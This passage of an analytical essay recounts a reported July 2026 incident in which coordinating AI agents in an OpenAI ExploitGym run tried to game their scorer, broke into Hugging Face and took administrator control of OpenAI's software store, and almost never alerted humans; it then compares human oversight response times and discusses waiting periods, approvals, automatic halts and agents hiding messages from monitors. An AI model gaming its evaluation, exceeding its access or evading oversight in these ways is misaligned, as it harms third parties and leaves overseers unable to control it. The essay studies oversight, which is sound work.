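The coordinator wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". At least three agents seem to have worked out the same technique before the agent whose version spread. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the earlier versions may not have spread because their inventors didn't post easy-to-use code with instructions. Agents also ignored holds on shared files. One agent had told everyone to leave certain files alone, found them overwritten, and rushed to restore them before a job ran the wrong version.

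But the biggest waste came from a mistake the group shared. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would examine their records and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers on the first night and received full marks.

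The agents spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. More communication didn't help, because their messages spread the same error. The founder passed it to the coordinator along with its notes. The agents lost far more time to this shared error than to any dispute over a file.

Accounts of the agents' aims differ. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that the agents intended to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI's technical report also describes a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 60% of the agents they classified were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records. They caution that the two motives were hard to separate.

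The reports also disagree about whether the collective succeeded. OpenAI writes that the collective completed its objectives, while Wijk and colleagues say that by 13 July it had not found the general way of fooling the scorer that it was looking for. The agents certainly got into Hugging Face, but only as a means to an end, so the speed of the break-in is weak evidence of how soon they would have reached their actual goal.

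### After the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. The eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process ended the runs, because agents whose budgets were running out would probably have discussed it beforehand.

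Activity then fell sharply. Hundreds of ordinary members stopped as well as the leaders, and the attack had found nothing useful about the scorer, so the drop doesn't show that the group couldn't work without its leaders. The remaining agents also kept going. According to OpenAI's list of events, they were copying Hugging Face's source code at 00:50 on 13 July, almost a day after the coordinators had gone. Later that morning, the agent that had introduced signatures was coordinating a new effort against OpenAI's own software store.

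What the agents had learned also remained usable after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that the earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access without repeating the earlier work. An operator that ends every run but leaves the group's files in place may face a faster group next time.

### How long people took

OpenAI had signs of trouble more than a month before the attack. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a message asking for a missing file, and other agents soon replied with messages of their own. Around 26 May, an internal team saw that an agent was using this improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

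On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the software store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. Staff investigated the next day, found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and took it offline. They rebuilt it by the early hours of 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. They had fixed the weakness they knew about, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that a message board existed or how much communication between agents mattered. Responders at the company had identified the board eight days before the store went offline. Agents set up the new board about a day after the tests restarted.

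Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, between 44 and 67 hours after they first got data out. Neither report gives the hour when Hugging Face first noticed them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July in a blog post that, Fortune notes, mentioned "tens of thousands of automated actions". OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

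The connection came from a separate alert at 12:03 on 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring picked up unusual activity around the software store. Agents extended their access to OpenAI's own systems before staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and called the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins during its own response, and had come across OpenAI's software store in its investigation.

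| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First message on the earlier board to an OpenAI team noticing such activity | 2 weeks |
| Alert that led responders to the board to OpenAI taking the store offline | 8 days |
| First data taken from Hugging Face to Hugging Face locking the agents out | 2 to 3 days |
| Lock-out to Hugging Face's disclosure | 3 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI finding the link | 4 days |
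| Alert of 19 July to OpenAI starting to stop the runs | 5.6 hours |
| OpenAI finding the link to its own disclosure | 1 day |

The agents turned most of their traffic to a new target in less than 12 hours. OpenAI took about nine days after the first data theft to connect the theft to its own agents. More than eight of those days passed before the alert of 19 July, and staff found the link by the end of the next day. Faster analysis after the alert could have saved at most a day and a half. Nearly all the delay came from noticing the attack and passing information on, so the overseer's margin was negative despite more than six weeks of warning.

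This comparison is a little unfair to the people. An agent only had to read a post and join in, while OpenAI's staff had to trace an intrusion they didn't know was theirs. The nine days didn't prolong the attack on Hugging Face, which ended with the lock-out on 13 July, but they left the tests running for another six days, and the agents used that time to get further into OpenAI's own systems.

The agents could have shortened the delay by alerting a human. A search of about 1,300 agents' records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so, and none did. Some said it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. This resembles the drop in reporting during Avalon-M1's training.

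OpenAI says it has since introduced automated monitoring of agents' reasoning that would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. If they cannot rule out a serious problem within another 30 minutes, it expects them to pause the activity. The second rule may matter more, because on 27 June responders received an alert and understood much of what it meant, but the run continued.

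Finding every copy of the model took longer still. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that involved the research model's family, but on 29 July they shut down a version they had missed. The public also had to wait for an explanation. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report appeared 36 days after the first disclosure.

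### Whether a single system would have been faster

A single system might have saved about a day. At about 08:00 on 9 July, the board's founder suggested looking for Hugging Face login details, but no agent found any that worked until almost 26 hours later. The agent that succeeded did so quickly once it took up the task, so much of the delay was probably spent waiting for the right agent to try. A single system that considered the idea important could have started at once, with no holds to negotiate or board to read.

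On the other hand, the long wait may mean that the search was hard and took many attempts. Different agents made the main discoveries. One suggested the target, another found the login details and made the breakthrough 19 hours later, and a third gained deeper access after another 11.5 hours. The first success tends to come sooner when many agents try different things.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, and reported the results to the others. An agent with only one run can't do this more than once. A single system controlling many runs could, so this advantage comes from having many attempts and doesn't require separate agents.

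It isn't clear from the record whether coordination sped the agents up or slowed them down, because no lone agent had the same tasks, tools and total computing budget. OpenAI also removed the details of the agents' budgets from the published investigation. Wijk and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The answer would have made little difference to the people involved, because even if coordination delayed the agents by the full 26 hours, their activity went unnoticed at OpenAI for much longer than that.

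### How far to trust the times

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, with about 1,300 agents' records and 1.2 million board entries to examine. The records gave each agent's approximate start and end times but not the times of individual actions. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock and estimated the times of the actions in between.

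They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes. However, known times tend to cluster, which makes the test too easy. Where they were sparse, an estimate could be off by hours, and at worst by about nine. The times of the main events are more reliable. The two reports differ by about two minutes on the time of the 11 July find, though both rely on OpenAI's data.

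The reports differ on some details. For example, Wijk and colleagues write that the agent found two working sets of login details on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14.

The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators say that it made errors they didn't catch for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, so it may have made their coordination look more impressive than it was. They saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked, apparently as small tests.

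Their understanding changed a lot between visits. The records they had on the second visit covered about 30% of the relevant activity, and the final set covered just over 90%. Until the third visit, they thought the main coordinator's name referred to a phase of a project.

Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or anything after 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the times of its own alerts and decisions. The company had an obvious interest in how those times looked, although its report concedes that some early signs could have led it to act sooner.

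## Comparing the result with the time human overseers need

In July 2026, OpenAI's staff took days to notice what their agents were doing, but began stopping them less than six hours after the alert of 19 July. The split between noticing and responding is different in other emergencies. A driver may see a hazard at once and need a second or two to brake, while a company may fail to notice an intruder for months. An estimate of the time overseers need therefore has to treat noticing, understanding, deciding and acting separately.

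### Wiener's argument

People can lose control of a machine by being too slow. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made this point in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He compared it to driving, where the car may hit a wall before we have seen the danger and reacted. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task, when criticism would be too late to prevent anything. He concluded that people's understanding of their machines has to develop as fast as the machines' performance.

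Wiener also pointed out that being able to stop a machine isn't enough. A patient with ataxia may have good muscles but be unable to stand, because the body sends no information about its position. In the same way, people with a working off switch "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

One of his examples is the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. If the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it. In another example, the owner of an automated bottle factory goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped production. Unsold bottles pile up faster than he learns about them, even though nothing in the factory happens at superhuman speed.

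Wiener's main evidence from real machines was that draughts programs could learn to beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He showed how people can lose control because they are slow, but he didn't measure how slow they are. Researchers in several fields have since measured it.

### From seconds to months

| Response | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Driver taking over from automation | 2.7 seconds | Average time from the alert or hazard to the first braking, steering or button press |
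| Operator in a nuclear control room | 30 minutes | Allowance for noticing, understanding and planning |
| Operator elsewhere in the plant | 60 minutes | Typical minimum allowance in international guidance |
| Organisation detecting an intruder | 14 days | Median time the intruder goes undetected |
| Organisation dealing with a data breach | 247 days | Average, with 183 days to identify the breach and 64 to contain it |

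The longest of these times is nearly eight million times the shortest. Drivers are fast because an alarm or an obvious hazard alerts them, they have only a few options, and their hands and feet are close to the controls. In a data breach, about three-quarters of the time passes before anyone notices the breach.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over from the automation, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, the longest coming from a group given a 60-second countdown. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in very urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. They were about a second faster the second time they had to take over, and 1.3 seconds slower if they were holding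 a device.

An alert saved about 0.6 seconds. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that alerts cut the time by 65%, a much larger effect. Alerts helped in each review, but the size of the benefit probably depends on how obvious the hazard is without an alert.

A driver may brake before understanding the situation. Zhang and colleagues discuss one earlier review that considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that found 10 seconds adequate. A safe allowance is therefore about three or four times the average response time. The same caution applies to overseers of AI agents, because a margin based on their average response time would often be negative in practice.

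Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a nuclear plant to stay safe for about 30 minutes without help from its operators. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains that this period starts when the plant alerts the operators, who can use it to notice the problem, watch it develop, diagnose it and plan a response. They then need more time to act. The plant's owner has to show that they would finish before it was too late, which is the same calculation as the overseer's margin.

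The 30-minute figure is a design principle, and ONR says it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and don't yet know what is happening. The guidance allows exceptions for simple cases. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm might need far less time, because the right response is always to stop the crane.

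Computer intrusions are probably the closest comparison for AI agents, because the intruder may be trying to stay hidden. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs.

The 247-day figure comes from IBM's annual study of 602 organisations, as reported in SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). According to ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), this was six days longer than in 2025. IBM's figure is much higher than Mandiant's partly because it includes containment and partly because it is an average, which a few very long cases can raise a lot.

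Attackers need far less time. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine they entered to others (the "breakout time"), and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Even a team that took half an hour to respond would be slightly too late in the average case. IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) claims that frontier models can shorten attacks from weeks to hours. Both companies sell defences against such attacks, so they have an interest in making the attacks sound fast.

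None of these studies timed people who oversee a thousand agents. Thirty minutes seems a reasonable estimate for a trained team that gets a clear alarm, and a day for people who first have to find out what is going on.

### The margin in the running example

The population needs 5.1 hours for the work, 1 hour for reporting and 15 minutes for discussion, or 6.35 hours in total. If overseers can't see anything unusual until the instances start to report, and nobody can undo the action once the population has committed to it, the warning window is the last 75 minutes.

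Now suppose the agents coordinate faster, with each manager taking in a report in 1 second instead of 2 minutes and a consensus protocol replacing the discussion. With three levels of managers and ten reports per manager, reporting takes 30 seconds, and the protocol adds less than a second. Managers would have no time to write summaries, so they would have to pass on something much shorter, such as scores, or send internal states instead of text. The decision time falls by only a fifth, from 6.35 hours to 5.1, but the warning window falls by more than 99%, from 75 minutes to about 30 seconds.

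A single system that works 100 times as fast as an ordinary instance would finish the task in an hour. It has no reporting stage, so if nobody can follow its reasoning, there may be no sign of a problem before it commits. If people can read its reasoning from the start and recognise the problem there, they have the whole hour to respond.

| System | Decision time | Warning window | Margin if overseers need 30 minutes | Margin if they need a day |
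|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population as estimated | 6.35 hours | 75 minutes | +45 minutes | −22.75 hours |
| Population with fast coordination | 5.1 hours | 30 seconds | −29.5 minutes | −24 hours |
| Fast single system, unreadable | 1 hour | none | −30 minutes | −24 hours |
| Fast single system, readable | 1 hour | 60 minutes | +30 minutes | −23 hours |

The fast population takes four hours longer to decide than the unreadable single system, but this gives overseers only 30 more seconds to respond. The readable single system decides in about a fifth of the time the fast population takes, yet it gives overseers an hour more to respond than they would otherwise have.

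The population could cause problems even if it coordinated much more slowly than that. If the discussion still took 15 minutes, overseers who need half an hour would have no margin left once managers could handle a report in 30 seconds.

Overseers who need a day are too late in every row of the table. They would be in time if a single orchestrator read all thousand reports, because that takes 33 hours, leaving them more than nine hours to spare. But a company that bought a thousand instances to save time would not keep that arrangement for long.

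### Overseers are a group too

The 30-minute figure assumes that a single team receives the alarm, understands it and has the authority to act. In many organisations, different people do these things. ONR allows for this when a control room has to send someone to another part of the plant. Its calculation then includes at least 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis, plus the time to pass on the instruction, travel and do the job.

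Suppose an analyst understands an alert after 30 minutes, but only a manager can order a pause. Each of the three managers takes two hours on average to reply. With the same formula as for a quorum of agents, the first reply comes after 40 minutes on average, the second after 1 hour 40 minutes and the third after 3 hours 40 minutes. If any one manager can order the pause, the response takes 70 minutes on average, which just fits into the 75-minute window. If two have to agree, it takes 2 hours 10 minutes and comes almost an hour too late.

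*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that several independent bodies should have authority to investigate and intervene in markets of AI agents, with clear paths for escalating problems. Having more bodies would make it more likely that one of them notices a problem. It would also speed up the response if each could order a pause alone, but slow it if they had to agree first. Letting each act alone would cause more mistaken pauses, though a mistaken pause is usually easier to reverse than a harmful action.

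Information also has to travel between organisations. In 48% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, someone other than the victim found the first evidence. During the July attack, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence for days before anyone connected the two parts.

A human overseer would need 5.4 minutes to read one 1,800-token report and 90 hours to read all 1,000. Reading only the ten summaries that reach the orchestrator would take 54 minutes, but the managers don't finish those until 40 minutes into the reporting stage, 35 minutes before the population commits. The overseer would therefore finish reading 19 minutes after the commitment.

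People under this kind of load may stop trying to understand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a supervisor must keep an accurate mental model of a large, varied stream of information, and cites early evidence that people who work with coding agents mostly rely on quick, routine judgement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that gave no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular problem. A quick approval can therefore mean the overseer skipped the second stage.

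AI can do some of the reading. A thousand copies of a monitoring model could read one report each within seconds, and in IBM's study, organisations that used AI and automation extensively detected and contained breaches sooner. This mainly shortens the time people take to notice a problem. They still have to decide whether to trust the monitor's output, and the investigators of the July attack found that the model they used for their analysis often adopted the agents' point of view.

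### Whether coordination delay helps

Some participants in online debates about AI safety expect coordination problems to give people time. They argue that agents will gradually get better at working together, so people will notice the harm before it becomes extreme and can still pull back. On this view, people gain hours while a population makes a particular decision, and perhaps years between the first clumsy attempts at coordination and the first competent ones. *Distributional AGI Safety* also treats coordination as detectable, and recommends that overseers watch for sudden jumps in a group's problem-solving ability, especially when its members also start to coordinate more and accumulate resources.

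Others doubt that people will gain anything. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that groups of agents can adapt and coordinate at machine speed, while human institutions investigate afterwards. Its main example is the roughly two months OpenAI took to understand the significance of its agents' unauthorised messages. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, likewise describes effective oversight as difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and interact with one another. Some people in online debates go further and expect coordination to be the easy part for AI, since copies of a model can share what they know at very high bandwidth.

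The hours gained within a single decision look fragile. In the running example they help only overseers who are already well prepared, and they disappear when reporting gets faster. A similar delay has already shrunk among human criminals. Kutscher describes gangs that specialise in breaking into networks and then hand over access to a second gang, which may install ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

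The gangs achieved this by settling the handover earlier, not by negotiating a thousand times faster. The first gang now often installs the second gang's preferred software during the break-in, so everything is agreed before the victim can see anything. According to Kutscher, most successful intrusions in 2025 still resulted from human and organisational failures, and he doesn't regard it as the year when AI became the direct cause of breaches. Ordinary criminals therefore removed nearly all of a visible coordination delay within three years, and AI agents could presumably do the same. However, most victims had probably gained little from the eight hours, given that the median intruder now goes undetected for two weeks.

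The hope that people will learn from early attempts has more support, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after the July attack. But that attack happened despite warning signs in May and June. Gradual improvement in agents' capabilities gives people time only if they respond to one incident before a more capable group causes the next.

That history also weakens the argument in War on the Rocks. Slower agents would not have helped much, because OpenAI's staff already had weeks of evidence and didn't treat it as urgent. Coordination speed would have been decisive only if the staff had been ready to respond within minutes or hours.

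### Making the window longer

Designers can lengthen the warning window instead of hoping that agents will be slow. They can make the first sign visible earlier or delay the point of no return, and both methods work for populations and single systems.

**Readable messages** let overseers see the first sign of a problem earlier. If overseers of the fast population could recognise the problem in its messages one hour after the start, the window would grow from 30 seconds to 4.1 hours without slowing the agents. Readable reasoning has the same benefit for a single system. The operator has to pay for people or programs to read everything, and has to do without faster channels such as internal states.

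Messages may also become harder to read over time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can drift from natural language towards formats that people can't interpret without special tools. They might do this because the new format is more efficient, or because it happened to work and they kept using it. Agents that wanted to avoid oversight could also hide messages inside ordinary text. An operator would have to keep checking that people can still follow the messages.

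**Required waiting periods** delay the point of no return. A 30-minute wait before the fast population acts would give overseers who need half an hour a margin of 30 seconds and lengthen the decision by about 10%. A one-day wait would do the same for the slower overseers, but it would lengthen a 5.1-hour decision to 29.1 hours and the single system's one-hour decision to 25 hours. Owners of faster systems give up a larger share of their speed advantage and have a stronger temptation to shorten the wait. *Regulating AI Agents* argues more generally that the burden of oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own.

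Agents could carry on with other work during the wait, but *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) notes that if people step in late, agents may have built further decisions on unchecked assumptions, and correcting them then takes more work. The paper recommends weighing the delay against how much human attention a check takes and what the person could still influence. A waiting period is also useless if nobody knows it has started.

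**Approval before irreversible steps** gives people time to intervene, because the agent can't take the step until a person approves it. The examples in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) include payments, emails to outsiders and changes to a live database. The paper argues that reviewing such steps afterwards isn't enough if the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights would be unacceptable.

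An approval that holds up everything adds to the serial part of the task. One 30-minute approval at the end would raise the fast population's decision time from 5.1 hours to 5.6 and lower its speed-up from 19.6 to about 18. But if each of the thousand instances needed a 2-minute approval from the same person, the approvals would take 33 hours. To reduce such delays, *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests pausing only the work that depends on the step awaiting approval. This requires keeping track of which work depends on which steps.

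People also review less carefully when requests are very frequent or leave them little time, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers it impossible for people to approve every action in long chains of work. It recommends setting checkpoints according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, and relaxing them for agents that have proved reliable.

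Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. If those shares applied to the thousand reports in the running example, one person would need about 27 hours of reading for the first system and 35 for the second.

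Rules designed for single agents can also fail in a population. The same paper cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. In the running example, a step takes a minute and each instance does only 5.7 minutes of parallel work. If a rule required a check after every ten steps an agent took, all thousand instances would finish their parallel work unchecked. If the rule counted steps across the whole population, it would require 570 checks.

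**Preset automatic halts** handle the first response instead of people. ONR expects automatic systems to deal with any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, which gives operators about that long to act. Operators must not be able to cancel a correct automatic response. The five-second trading pause in Chicago during the flash crash also took effect before anyone could have ordered it.

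Checking for the conditions that trigger a halt need not take long. *AIR* (2026), which tested automatic responses to incidents caused by AI agents, found that the checks took a small fraction of the agents' running time, although they added some processing to safe tasks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that central controls can also reduce how much agents do in parallel, and that the whole system may come to depend on one component.

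False alarms could take more time than the checks. If each of the thousand instances had a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm during a task, there would be one per task on average. If each alarm stopped the whole population for 30 minutes while people investigated, the halts would take as much time on average as a 30-minute wait before every decision. An operator could require several alarms before a halt, but then a real problem would have longer to spread. Only things the designers thought to measure can trigger a halt, so messages on a channel that nobody had approved might not trigger one.
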